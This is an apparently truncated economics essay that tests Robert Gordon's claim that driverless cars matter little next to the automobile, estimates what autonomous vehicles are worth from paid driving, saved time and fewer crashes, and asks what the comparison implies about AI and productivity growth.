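# Robert Gordon's comparison of driverless cars with the automobile, and what it implies about AI and growth

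## What Gordon claimed, and why the car mattered so much

Robert J. Gordon is an American macroeconomist at Northwestern University who studies inflation, productivity and long-run growth. Since 2012 he has argued that American living standards will rise far more slowly in the coming decades than they did in the twentieth century. In a short passage of that argument, he says driverless cars offer little compared with the invention of the car itself, which replaced the horse and changed American farms, shops and cities within a few decades. Sceptics have since used the same comparison to argue against the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will transform economic growth.

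Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more or better equipment or because they are better educated. Economists attribute any rise that these don't explain to total factor productivity (TFP), which they often treat as a measure of innovation. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out consumer surplus, so an invention can improve life a great deal and barely show in the growth statistics.

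Gordon sorts modern inventions into three industrial revolutions. The first, beginning in the late eighteenth century, brought the steam engine, the cotton mill and the railway. The second covers the inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, and their spread until about 1970. The third is computing, the internet and digital communication since about 1960. He ranks the second well above the third. The main evidence is a set of growth rates in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Gordon 2016), which summarizes his book of that year. Output per hour in the United States grew 1.50 percent a year from 1890 to 1920, 2.82 percent from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Education and additional capital contributed about the same amount in each period, so the faster growth of the middle period came from total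 factor productivity (TFP), which rose almost three times as fast as it did before or after.

### The driverless-car passage

Gordon (2014) made the comparison in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, where he answered critics of a paper he had published two years earlier. Some of them, including the economic historian Joel Mokyr, objected that nobody can forecast inventions. Gordon replied that people often have. Jules Verne described motor cars with gas combustion engines in a manuscript of 1863. In 1900 a writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* predicted that automobiles would become cheaper than horses were at the time and would replace every horse-drawn vehicle. Gordon reasoned that if people could foresee the great inventions of the twentieth century, it is fair to compare the importance of those inventions with that of the ones people foresee today.

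Gordon's own examples weaken this argument because they show that a list of foreseeable inventions can leave out the most important one. The designers of the 1939–40 New York World's Fair foresaw superhighways, the spread of television and the kitchens of the 1950s, but missed the computer, on which the whole third industrial revolution depends.

Gordon lists four areas of progress for the next few decades: medical advances; small robots and 3-D printing; big data; and driverless vehicles. He puts driverless vehicles last because their benefits are "so minor compared to the invention of the car itself". He also compares them with the safety improvements that had cut deaths per vehicle mile tenfold since 1950.

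He then separates cars from trucks. People ride in cars to get somewhere, often to work or to the shops, so they have to be in the car whether or not they are driving it. A driverless car only changes what they can do on the way. A driver in 2014 could already make phone calls over Bluetooth and play music from the internet; a passenger in a driverless car could also look at a screen and answer e-mail. Gordon judges that gain in consumer surplus to be smaller than the gain from the iPhone, smaller still compared with the gain from the web or online shopping, and far smaller than the gain from the automobile.

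Trucks interest Gordon more, since a driverless truck could raise labour productivity by delivering the same goods with fewer hours of work. But truck drivers make up a very small share of American employment, and driving, by Gordon's reckoning, is only half of what they do, so somebody would still have to do the rest if software took over the driving. A driver for the parcel company UPS finds the package inside the truck, carries it to the building and decides whether to leave it on the front porch or hide it at the back. A driver who supplies a supermarket loads cases of Coca-Cola onto a dolly and puts them on the shelves by hand.

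Gordon thus judges cars by consumer surplus and trucks by productivity. His forecast concerns output per hour, and a more pleasant commute hardly enters GDP, so the forecast would change little even if commuters valued that commute far more than Gordon supposes. Automating trucks, taxis and other paid driving could change it. In estimating the gain to passengers, he counts the commuter's freed attention but omits the crashes that better driving might prevent and the trips that people who cannot drive might make. A full estimate of what driverless cars are worth would include both.

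AI plays a small part in the 2014 paper. Gordon remarks that enthusiasts for big data sometimes call it "artificial intelligence", and he treats driverless vehicles separately. The term also appears in the heading above his paragraphs on small robots, which mostly concern Baxter, a stationary robot priced at $25,000. He objects to big data mainly because companies use most of it for marketing, to take customers from one another. One airline studies its frequent-flyer records to win back passengers, its rival does the same, and the economy as a whole gains little. That objection concerns data analysis as firms practised it around 2013. When Gordon compared driverless cars with the automobile, he was not judging AI in general, which he gave its own place on the list only later.

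Gordon was still doubtful about driverless vehicles in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). A reviewer of the book in Democracy Journal reports that he expects no gains from small robots, 3-D printing, big data or driverless vehicles. He is milder in *The end of economic growth* (2016), a magazine extract from the book, where he calls the likely importance of driverless cars "a matter for debate".

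Gordon's argument had changed further by *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018). He drops the example of the commuter with the e-mail and instead questions whether the technology is ready. Drawing on a 2016 evaluation in *Consumer Reports*, he says that software and maps could not yet guide a car along unmarked rural roads in the dark, and that snow could hide the lane markings. He expects long-distance truckers to lose their jobs to the technology first, and repeats that drivers who bring parcels to houses or beer to supermarkets also unload. These claims differ from the one he made in 2014. Engineers can solve a problem with snow, but he had argued then that even a driverless car that worked perfectly would offer its passengers little.

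### What the car replaced

The other half of Gordon's comparison is the spread of motor vehicles between 1900 and 1930. According to Gordon, Americans had registered only 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and 26.8 million three decades later. That works out to growth of about 30 percent a year. He also reports that by 1929 there were 89 motor vehicles for every 100 households, and that 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned one. The Iowa figure is perhaps more telling, because it is a share of actual owners, and farmers had relied on horses for both transport and farm work. The national ratio includes firms' trucks and families' second cars, so it does not mean that 89 percent of households had a car.

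Feeding horses took about a quarter of American agricultural land. Gordon observes that when cars and other motor vehicles replaced horses, that land became free for other uses. This may be the clearest case of an effect that driverless cars don't have, since a commuter who no longer has to steer still needs a car, a road and fuel.

In cities, the car made the streets cleaner. Gordon considers the disappearance of horses and their manure from urban streets between 1900 and 1930 one of the most compelling examples of consumer surplus missing from GDP. Nobody bought clean streets, so GDP didn't include their value. He uses the example to argue that GDP has always left out such benefits, and left out more of them in the past. He is answering economists who suspect that growth only looks slow today because GDP ignores free internet services. GDP also left out part of the improvement in cars themselves.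 Gordon points out that the United States had no consumer price index for automobiles before 1936, whereas after World War II statisticians carefully adjusted car prices for changes in quality.

Gordon does not put a figure on the value of the clean streets. In the later paper he concedes that a proper comparison would require estimates of the consumer surplus from the older inventions, but says that their value would "surely outweigh" that of the free internet services that arrived between 2006 and 2016. That seems likely for his whole list, which also includes running water and the conquest of infant mortality, but for the car alone it remains a judgement.

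The car helped make rural families less isolated. More than half of American men worked in farming in 1870, and Gordon lists isolation, along with darkness and early death, among the conditions from which the following century freed people. Travel and mail delivery each ended part of that isolation. Gordon traces parcel post and rural free delivery, which carried mail out to farms, to the spread of the railways and the invention of the motor car. Parcels mattered because by the 1920s most women's clothing came from retailers that had not existed in 1870, which for rural customers meant mail-order catalogues.

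Motor vehicles also created demand for what Gordon calls "complementary inventions", such as highways, personal travel and supermarkets, which make the car more valuable and owe much of their own value to it. A large shop on the edge of town, for example, needs customers who can drive there and carry a week's food home. Some of these complements came late. The government built most of the interstate highway system between 1958 and 1972, three decades or more after nearly every Iowa farmer had a vehicle. Gordon attributes much of the economic progress up to 1972 to this gradual completion of what the earlier inventions had begun.

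This matters for productivity because output per hour depends partly on how fast people and goods move. Gordon says cars and trucks sped up horizontal travel much as the lifts that builders installed by the thousand in the 1920s sped up vertical travel. The timing fits, since motor vehicles were too new before 1920 to affect national productivity much, and the half-century of fast productivity growth began just as they became common.

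Gordon credits the car and electric power, which factories were adopting in the same years, for the exceptionally fast growth between 1920 and 1970, but he doesn't divide the gain between them. He also holds that unions, higher wages and shorter hours raised productivity in the 1930s, and that manufacturers learned better methods under the pressure of war production. Because the car's share of the growth is unknown, it is hard to use the car as a unit of measurement for anything else.

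### Why such changes happen only once

Gordon argues that growth has been slower since 1970 because the largest improvements had natural limits, and Americans reached them. The share of urban homes with electricity and running water cannot rise above 100 percent, so once practically every home had both, connecting homes could add no more growth. Similarly, infant mortality fell from about 20 percent to almost nothing between 1900 and 1950, and because it cannot go below zero, no later invention can repeat a fall of that size.

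Gordon counts the increase in travel speed, from hoof and sail in 1820 to the Boeing 707 in 1958, among the "one-time-only changes" in human life, along with the move from country to city and the arrival of an even indoor temperature. He reports that the urban share of the population rose from 24.9 percent in 1870 to 73.7 percent in 1970. That share cannot triple again. Motor vehicles, likewise, could free the land that grew horse feed and clear the streets of manure only once.

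The ratio of motor vehicles to households can exceed 100 percent because a household can own two cars, though Gordon lists it among the figures that cannot. His underlying point still holds, since a family's first car replaces travel by horse or on foot, while a second adds convenience.

Gordon's argument establishes that these particular gains will not recur. It does not rule out an equally large change in some other part of life, and in 2018 he denied claiming that everything important has already been invented. His conclusion that growth will stay slow also depends on the premise that recent and future inventions affect less of life than the old ones did. For the recent past, he points out that progress since 1970 has been concentrated in entertainment, communications and information technology. Business and household spending in those areas was only about 7 percent of US GDP in 2014,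 while cars and trucks did the same job as in 1970 with more comfort and safety.

Gordon's evidence about the coming decades is his list of four foreseeable inventions. The driverless car supports his argument best because it improves the car, which had its great effect by replacing something quite different.

### Where the comparison sits in the forecast

Gordon forecasts productivity growth by taking its past rate and subtracting an expected loss from education, without using the comparison between driverless cars and the automobile. Growth accountants usually divide the growth of output per hour among capital, education and TFP. Gordon counts capital and TFP together as innovation, because he thinks firms keep investing only when there are new kinds of equipment to buy. Without technological change, as the economist Evsey Domar put it, they would just be piling wooden plows on top of wooden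 plows. Gordon assumes that innovation will contribute as much over the next forty years as it did over the last forty, when output per hour grew by 1.59 percent a year. He expects education to contribute less than before, because the share of Americans finishing high school and college has nearly stopped rising. His figure for this loss, 0.27 percentage points a year, comes from the Harvard economist Dale Jorgenson. Subtracting it from 1.59 gives 1.32 percent, which Gordon rounds to 1.3.

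The rest of the forecast concerns what Gordon calls headwinds, forces other than innovation that slow the growth of living standards. Education is one of them, and the table shows the others after productivity.

| Step in the 2014 forecast | Percent a year |
|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour, 1972–2012 | 1.59 |
| Slower gains in education | −0.27 |
| **Forecast growth of output per hour** | **1.3** |
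| Fewer hours worked per person, as the population ages and people leave the labour force | −0.4 |
| **Forecast growth of output per person** | **0.9** |
| Rising inequality | −0.5 |
| **Forecast income growth of the bottom 99 percent** | **0.4** |
| Higher taxes or lower benefits, to contain public debt | −0.2 |
| **Forecast growth of their income after taxes and benefits** | **0.2** |

For comparison with the last line, output per person grew by 2.0 percent a year from 1891 to 2007. Gordon attributes about two thirds of the drop to the headwinds and the other third to a slowdown in innovation that had already happened. Output per hour grew by 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, and by 1.59 percent afterwards. Over forty years, growth of 2.36 percent multiplies output per hour by about 2.5, and growth of 1.3 percent multiplies it by about 1.7.

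So the forecast doesn't depend on pessimism about future inventions, as Gordon himself insists. The figure of 1.59 percent comes from forty years in which Americans got the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone, and Gordon assumes that the next forty will bring innovations worth as much. His forecast could therefore still hold even if he was wrong about driverless cars and they turn out to matter as much as the web. For new inventions to prove the forecast too low, all of them together, including driverless cars, would have to be worth more than those of the computer age. Gordon uses the passage on driverless cars to make that seem unlikely, which supports the forecast but is not its basis.

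The book's forecast depends more on such doubts. Gordon leaves out the years from 1994 to 2004, when the internet reached offices and output per hour grew by 2.26 percent a year, because he considers that decade unlikely to be repeated. Growth in the remaining years since 1970 averages 1.38 percent. He subtracts 0.18 points for education and arrives at 1.20 percent a year for 2015 to 2040. If he had included 1994 to 2004, the average would have been the 1.62 percent he reports for 1970 to 2014, and the same subtraction would have given 1.44 percent. His forecast is about a quarter of a point lower because he assumes that no new technology will do in those 25 years what the internet did in ten, so it depends a good deal on whether he has judged the new technologies correctly.

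## How much driverless cars are worth

Gordon judged that passengers in driverless cars would gain little from not having to steer, and that few Americans drive for a living. We can test both judgements with rough arithmetic, assuming that the whole country has switched to driverless vehicles and that the US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, as it does now.

### Paid driving

The best-known estimate of how much automating driving jobs would raise productivity comes from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), who expect more from new technology than Gordon does. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, they started from the 3.5 million people who worked in private industry as motor vehicle operators in 2016, including truck, taxi and bus drivers. They supposed that with autonomous vehicles 1.5 million people could do the same work. Private employment outside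 farming was 122 million, so the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers, a gain of 1.7 percent in output per worker. If the change took ten years, it would add about 0.17 percentage points a year to productivity growth for that decade and nothing afterwards.

That would lift Gordon's forecast of 1.3 percent a year to nearly 1.5 percent, a noticeable change. But the total gain is limited because drivers are, as Gordon said, a "tiny slice" of the workforce. They made up only 2.9 percent of private employment, so even if software replaced every one of them, output per worker would rise by just 3 percent (122/118.5).

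His point about unloading changes the result only a little. If driving is half the job, as he reckoned, and software took over that half for all 3.5 million drivers, the gain would be 1.5 percent instead of 1.7. Whether a firm can separate the driving from the rest of the job matters more. A long-distance truck could cross several states with nobody on board, and depot workers could unload one truck after another. A parcel van stops every few minutes and needs someone on board to carry the parcels, so making it self-driving would save few paid hours.

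A bigger problem with the 1.7 percent is that the saving becomes extra output only if the two million former drivers find other jobs in which they produce as much as the average worker, and drivers earn less than average. At about $60,000 a year each in pay and benefits, their labour is worth $120 billion, or 0.4 percent of GDP. Firms would also have to pay for the sensors and for people to watch over the vehicles. Waymo's robotaxis already get help from remote staff when they run into problems, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

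*The Employment Impact of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the U.S. Department of Commerce, gives a much larger number that is sometimes cited in this debate. In 2015, 15.5 million U.S. workers, about one in nine, were in occupations that automated vehicles could affect to varying degrees. Some 12 million of them were not professional drivers but drove in the course of other work, as an electrician does between customers. If these people spend a tenth of their working hours driving, and driverless vehicles let them do something useful in half of that time, the gain equals the work of 600,000 people, or about half a percent of private employment. The total labour saved would therefore be far less than the work of 15.5 million people.

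### Travellers' time

Most driving is unpaid. The yearly value of freeing people from it is the hours they drive each year, times the value of an hour, times the share of the burden that disappears when the car drives itself.

Americans drive cars and other light vehicles roughly 3 trillion miles a year. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that takes 100 billion hours. When the US Department of Transportation appraises road projects, it values an hour of personal travel at half the median household's hourly income, now about $20. At that rate, all the time spent driving is worth about $2 trillion a year.

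Gordon and his critics disagree about the share. Gordon thought it was small, because drivers can already make calls and listen to music. If it is a tenth, the gain is $200 billion. The economist Eli Dourado took nearly the opposite view in an early reply to Gordon, *The third Industrial Revolution has only just begun*. He wrote that a morning commute spent working, or an evening one spent relaxing, is "almost like no commute at all". Gordon had observed that travel has not become faster since the Boeing 707. Dourado answered by proposing a measure of effective speed, which is distance divided by wasted time. Someone who covers 15 miles in half an hour travels at 30 miles an hour, but if only ten of those minutes are wasted, the effective speed is 90.

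Taken literally, Dourado's measure overstates the benefit, since the traveller still gets home half an hour later. Train commuters can already read and work, and most would still pay for a shorter journey. A share between a quarter and a half seems more plausible, which gives $500 billion to $1 trillion a year. This is the least certain of the estimates, because few people have commuted in driverless cars for long.

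Changes in congestion could raise or lower the figure. Cars that crash less and follow each other more closely would free road space. But people who don't mind sitting in a car will take longer trips, and a car that drives itself home adds an empty trip.

### Crashes

Gordon gave safety little weight, citing the tenfold improvement since 1950, but preventing crashes is worth a lot of money. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put the economic cost of crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, including medical care, lost work and damaged property. Adding the value of lost life and health brought its estimate to about $1.37 trillion. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who puts the yearly toll at 40,000 people killed and 2.4 million injured.

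The evidence that driverless cars could prevent most of this comes mainly from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In its own analysis, Waymo found that its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers.

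Waymo chose the method, and some of its choices affect the result. It raised the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The benchmark leaves out freeways. It also averages over all drivers, including those who are drunk or tired, so the comparison does not show that Waymo drives better than a careful person. The category of serious crashes includes deaths, but 271 million miles is too short a distance to say much about deaths alone, since American drivers average only a little over one death per 100 million miles. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua in an interview that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the older miles were driven by a somewhat different system.

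Independent researchers reached a similar result with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied crash reports from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The researchers counted only crashes that they judged, case by case, a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

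If driverless cars everywhere prevented 80 percent of the harm from crashes, they would save about $270 billion in economic costs, or $1.1 trillion with life and health included. If they prevented 50 percent, they would save $170 billion, or nearly $700 billion by the broader measure. The lower figures may be the safer guess for a whole country, because it includes freeways, country roads and winter driving.

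Gordon's comparison with the years since 1950 still holds in one sense, because earlier improvements in safety left fewer deaths to prevent. When the number of deaths over a given distance falls from 10 to 1, it falls by nine. A further fall of 80 percent prevents only 0.8 more.

### Access, parking and where people live

Some benefits are harder to price. People who are blind, frail or too young to drive can already take a taxi, if they can afford one and live where taxis run. Driverless cars would help them to the extent that rides became cheaper and easier to get. The gain could be very large for an individual, but far fewer people would benefit from it than from the time saved.

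Driverless cars could also reduce the capital needed for each mile of travel. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the typical car is parked 95 percent of the time, and in a dense city a driverless one could carry other people during those hours. Their 1.7 percent estimate leaves out this gain. Rush hour limits the gain, since many commuters want a car at the same time.

Driverless cars might come closest to repeating the effect of the original car by changing where people live. If people mind an hour on the road half as much as before, some will accept a longer commute for a bigger or cheaper house, and land that was too remote will become useful. But they would be moving further along existing roads, which is a smaller change than the one that followed the arrival of the car.

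### What GDP would miss

Leaving out the benefits without a reliable price, the estimates are as follows.

| Benefit of a complete switch | Calculation | Value per year | Would GDP include it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid driving | 2 million drivers × $60,000 | $120 billion | Yes |
| Travellers' time | 100 billion hours × $20 × 25–50% | $500 billion to $1 trillion | Hardly |
| Crashes, economic costs only | $340 billion × 80% | $270 billion | In part |
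| Crashes, with life and health | $1.37 trillion × 80% | $1.1 trillion | Mostly not |

The last two rows overlap, so any total should include only one of them. The total is about $0.9 trillion to $2.2 trillion a year, equal to 3 to 7 percent of GDP, but most of it would never appear in GDP. Fewer crashes might even lower some parts of GDP, because the work of body shops and emergency rooms counts as output.

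Joel Mokyr, Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, argued in the Wall Street Journal in August 2014 that GDP will become increasingly misleading as innovation speeds up, according to Northwestern University's summary, *Gloomy Economic Stats Don’t Tell the Full Story* (2014). In a passage that National Review quotes, he wrote that if driverless cars or telecommuting halved the time Americans spend commuting, the national accounts would not show it, yet millions of people would be substantially better off.

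Gordon gave his usual answer, that GDP missed even more benefits in the past, in a 2016 interview about his book (HeraldNet, *U.S. is running short of new ideas, economist argues*). Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree at least that unmeasured benefits are not new. They also cite several studies, using different methods and data, as evidence that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the recent productivity slowdown.

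This answer supports Gordon's ranking of inventions but not his claim that passengers would gain little, on which Mokyr has the better case. But as a commentator in National Review pointed out, the government cannot tax the saved time unless people use it to work longer. Unmeasured gains such as easier commutes would therefore not reduce the public debt, which is one of Gordon's headwinds.

### Gordon's 25 years

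All of this assumes a complete switch to driverless cars, which Gordon doubted would happen soon in the United States. In the HeraldNet interview, he said that the country had 200 million cars that needed drivers, and that the safety benefits would come in the distant future, when driverless cars had replaced them all. He thought it "pretty safe" to say that this would take much longer than 25 years, or until well past 2041.

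Gordon will almost certainly be right about complete replacement. Waymo's US fleet had 4,488 vehicles in November 2026 (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). But driverless cars can bring benefits before they replace every human driver. Waymo built its safety record on streets full of ordinary cars, and a passenger in a driverless car can answer e-mail even if people are driving the cars nearby.

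Driverless cars' share of miles can also rise much faster than their share of vehicles, because a robotaxi is in use for most of the day. Pulse 2.0's *Waymo* reports that the company had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025, so its cars covered about 100 million in the next six months. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) puts the fleet at nearly 4,000 that June. Each car therefore averaged at least 25,000 miles in half a year, or 50,000 a year, compared with about 11,000 for an average American car.

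Waymo's fleet is now a little over half as large as the country's stock of registered motor vehicles in 1900. If the number of driverless cars grew as fast as the number of motor vehicles did over the following thirty years, there would be roughly 27 million of them by the late 2050s. That is only about a tenth of the number of vehicles today, but at 50,000 miles a year each, they would cover more than 40 percent of the miles driven today. The real share would probably be lower, because some of those miles would be empty trips between passengers and the first robotaxis serve the busiest places. Even so, driverless cars could already matter a good deal in cities by Gordon's deadline of 2041, about halfway through that period.

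Ten years later, Gordon's technical doubts about snow, rain and unmarked rural roads at night still partly hold. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, but it publishes mileage for Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta, where it seldom snows. Earlier in 2026 it issued a recall related to flooding. IIHS notes that no car yet drives itself under all conditions.

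Waymo has had more trouble lately with freeways than with the weather. It began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and gradually resumed service from late July. On November 11 the state barred it from freeways. Sataua reports that three cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in all its markets. The recall that followed covers eleven incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Rivers writes that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

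A second recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had already finished that software update on November 6. A company that can correct all its cars at once has an advantage over any driving school if the correction works, but it doesn't always. NHTSA is investigating why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after the update that should have prevented it. Claims Journal also mentions federal investigations of a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

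The freeway ban is probably the most important of these setbacks for the estimates. Driverless vehicles would save the most time and labour on long commutes and long-distance trucking, which both depend on freeways.

Gordon's interviewer in 2016 objected that Gordon had described the first automobiles in much the same way, since they had no tops and drivers had to start them with a hand crank. Gordon replied that he was careful not to predict anything beyond the next 25 years. The objection is a good answer to his list of technical faults, because engineers fixed the early car's faults and may well fix these. It is weaker against his 2014 argument, which did not depend on such faults.

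### Whether "minor" survives

Gordon's comparison holds up well for productivity. Output per hour grew 1.32 percentage points a year faster from 1920 to 1970 than in the three decades before. If the car accounted for only a tenth of that speedup, it raised output per hour by nearly 7 percent over those fifty years. Replacing every professional driver in the country would raise it by 3 percent at most.

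Driverless cars could be worth 3 to 7 percent of GDP and save tens of thousands of lives a year, so "minor" is the wrong word for their effect on people's lives as a whole. Gordon's claim that they would matter less than the iPhone is especially doubtful when the crashes they could prevent are counted. They may still be minor "compared to the invention of the car itself", because most of their measurable value comes from reducing the driving time, drivers' wages and crashes that came with the car. On the trips people already make, they can't save more than those costs. To matter as much as the car did, they would have to change which trips people make and where they live, and there is little evidence of that so far.

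## From driverless cars to AI in general

Gordon's comparison became part of an argument about AI because he made it while answering Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), they wrote that digital technology had reached an "inflection point" and that faster progress would follow. Their evidence included computers that had beaten the best human players at chess and the quiz show Jeopardy. Gordon complained that their book jumps from the steam engine to the computer, leaving out electricity and the combustion engine. He added that technological optimists in general offer no dates or growth rates, "just a haze of incantations about artificial intelligence" and the growth of data. When Gordon debated McAfee on The Economist's website in June 2013 about whether technological change is accelerating, readers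 voted for McAfee by 71 percent to 29.

Gordon spoke about AI more directly in March 2025, in an interview for Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said. He expects AI to raise productivity, but by less than electricity or computers did. As evidence, he pointed to the modest growth of the last twenty years, despite the arrival of smartphones and the app economy. He called those inventions "minor" compared with the change from horses to trucks and from trains to airplanes. He also doubted that AI can currently automate a large enough share of work tasks to make much difference to the whole economy, but said he would be glad to be surprised.

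The word "minor" appears in both statements, but Gordon was describing driverless cars in 2014 and smartphones and apps in 2025. In neither case did he say that driverless cars show how much AI as a whole can do. To get from his comparison to that conclusion, a sceptic needs three further claims:

1. Driverless cars are typical of what AI has to offer.
2. People can already foresee AI's main uses, so the list is not missing a much larger one.
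3. The digital inventions of recent decades are the right guide to how much AI will raise productivity.

Gordon has argued that people can foresee important inventions, and he uses recent digital inventions as a guide to AI. But others who borrow his comparison, not Gordon himself, claim that driverless cars are typical of AI.

### Whether driverless cars are typical

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI appears to meet all three conditions, citing its growing use, new products such as coding assistants, and the rapid improvement of the models.

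If they are right, we can't infer much about AI's total effect from one use. Gordon's own history of electricity is an example. Thomas Edison made a working light bulb in 1879 and was selling power in lower Manhattan by 1882. According to Gordon, the same invention led to elevators, power tools, household appliances and air conditioning. Someone who judged electricity in 1882 by comparing the bulb with a gas lamp would have missed nearly all of these later uses.

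But general-purpose technologies differ in how much they add to growth. Syverson (2026) puts the computer in the same class as electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Gordon thinks the computer did far less for growth than either. So classing AI as a general-purpose technology gives us a good reason to stop using driverless cars as a measure of AI, but it doesn't provide a better measure.

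The range of jobs that AI could affect is more informative. Replacing every professional driver would raise output per worker by 3 percent at most, because so few Americans drive for a living. Goldman Sachs has forecast that generative AI could raise US productivity by 15 percent over ten years once firms have widely adopted it. That is five times as much, and would add about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth during that period. The forecast may be too high. Gordon's remark about the share of tasks that AI can automate is a better argument than the one about cars, since it applies to the whole economy. Its weakness is that it describes only what AI can "currently" automate, and that share can rise.

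### Whether anyone can foresee AI's uses

Joel Mokyr argued that nobody can forecast inventions, partly because they depend on tools that don't exist yet. Gordon repeats his example that Louis Pasteur could not have discovered that germs cause disease without the better microscope lenses of the 1820s. Mokyr expected today's new tools, such as DNA sequencing machines, powerful computers and very fast search, to bring discoveries too, and his optimism did not rest on driverless cars or small robots.

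Gordon answered with the successful forecasts of Jules Verne and the *Ladies' Home Journal*. The magazine's 1900 article also predicted air conditioning, ready-cooked meals, photographs sent by wire from a battle in China, and strawberries the size of baseballs. Gordon mentions the strawberries but passes over them as unimportant. They are a problem for his argument because a reader in 1900 had no way to pick out the good predictions, which is easy to do a century later.

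Even with a good forecasting record, Gordon would need a complete list of AI's uses to put a ceiling on its effect. He admits that the designers of the 1939–40 World's Fair missed the computer. His own 2014 list of four foreseeable advances omitted most of the uses of AI that economists now discuss, such as writing software, answering customers and drafting legal documents. McAfee (2026), in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, reports that the economist Daniel Rock told him at the end of one working day that he had written 10,000 lines of production-ready code. Gordon compiled his list from what optimists were predicting at the time, so the optimists missed these uses too.

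One of the forecasts Gordon praises also counts against his argument. In a 1949 essay that the *New York Times* turned down, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines that learn from experience. He expected the new machines to make routine factory workers not worth hiring at any wage. Gordon cites Wiener to show that somebody foresaw the computer age. But Wiener was also predicting AI, and the effect he expected was much larger than that of a driverless car.

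Mokyr's point about tools has gained some support since. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already appears to be speeding up research. Their examples include AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI's recent result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But better tools don't guarantee more valuable discoveries. DNA sequencing is one of Mokyr's own examples, yet Gordon found the medical results of genome research disappointing. He also described drug companies as spending more and more to get less. And if nobody can forecast inventions, optimists can't forecast a boom either.

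### Smartphones, computers and the J-curve

Those who think slow growth today is weak evidence of AI's eventual effect usually cite the productivity J-curve, a term Brynjolfsson coined with Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to retrain its staff and redesign their jobs. Statisticians count the hours this takes but miss most of what those hours produce, because the firm doesn't sell the results. Suppose a firm moves 10 of its 100 workers from serving customers to reorganising its work around AI. Sales fall by about a tenth while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by about as much. Once the ten return to their old jobs and the new methods take effect, output per hour rises above its starting level. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

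Such delays have good precedents. Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that electricity took about thirty years to pay off fully. Personal computers also disappointed for years. Much of the American revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to reorganise their deliveries and stock, according to a February 2026 Economist article in The Nightly, *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*. Gordon himself accepts that computers had a delayed effect, giving the example of airport check-in kiosks, which used technology from the late 1990s but reached lobbies only between 2001 and 2004.

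Gordon objects that output per hour grew by only 0.75 percent a year between early 2010 and the autumn of 2013, while Americans were buying smartphones and tablets. A J-curve could explain three bad years. The whole period from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, when productivity in business outside farming grew by 1.5 percent a year, is harder to explain that way. By then the iPhone was twelve years old, and the expected productivity gains had still not appeared.

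Smartphones, however, are a poor guide to AI. They mainly changed how people communicate and spend their free time, and Gordon says that office work had more or less stopped changing by 2005. An AI system that answers a customer or drafts a contract does work that a firm would otherwise pay a person to do. Office computers and the internet are a closer precedent. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe Gordon's view of that episode as a one-time gain from installing computers across the economy. By Gordon's figures, growth in output per hour rose from 1.38 percent a year to 2.54 percent between 1996 and 2004, then fell to 1.33 percent. The extra growth left output per hour nearly 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI had the same effect, the gain would be about three times as large as that from replacing every driver in the country, and the extra growth would end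 after eight years.

Without a time limit, the J-curve can explain away any disappointing figure. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) quotes a note in which Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, reasonably writes that maybe AI has a J-curve effect and "maybe not".

### The bet

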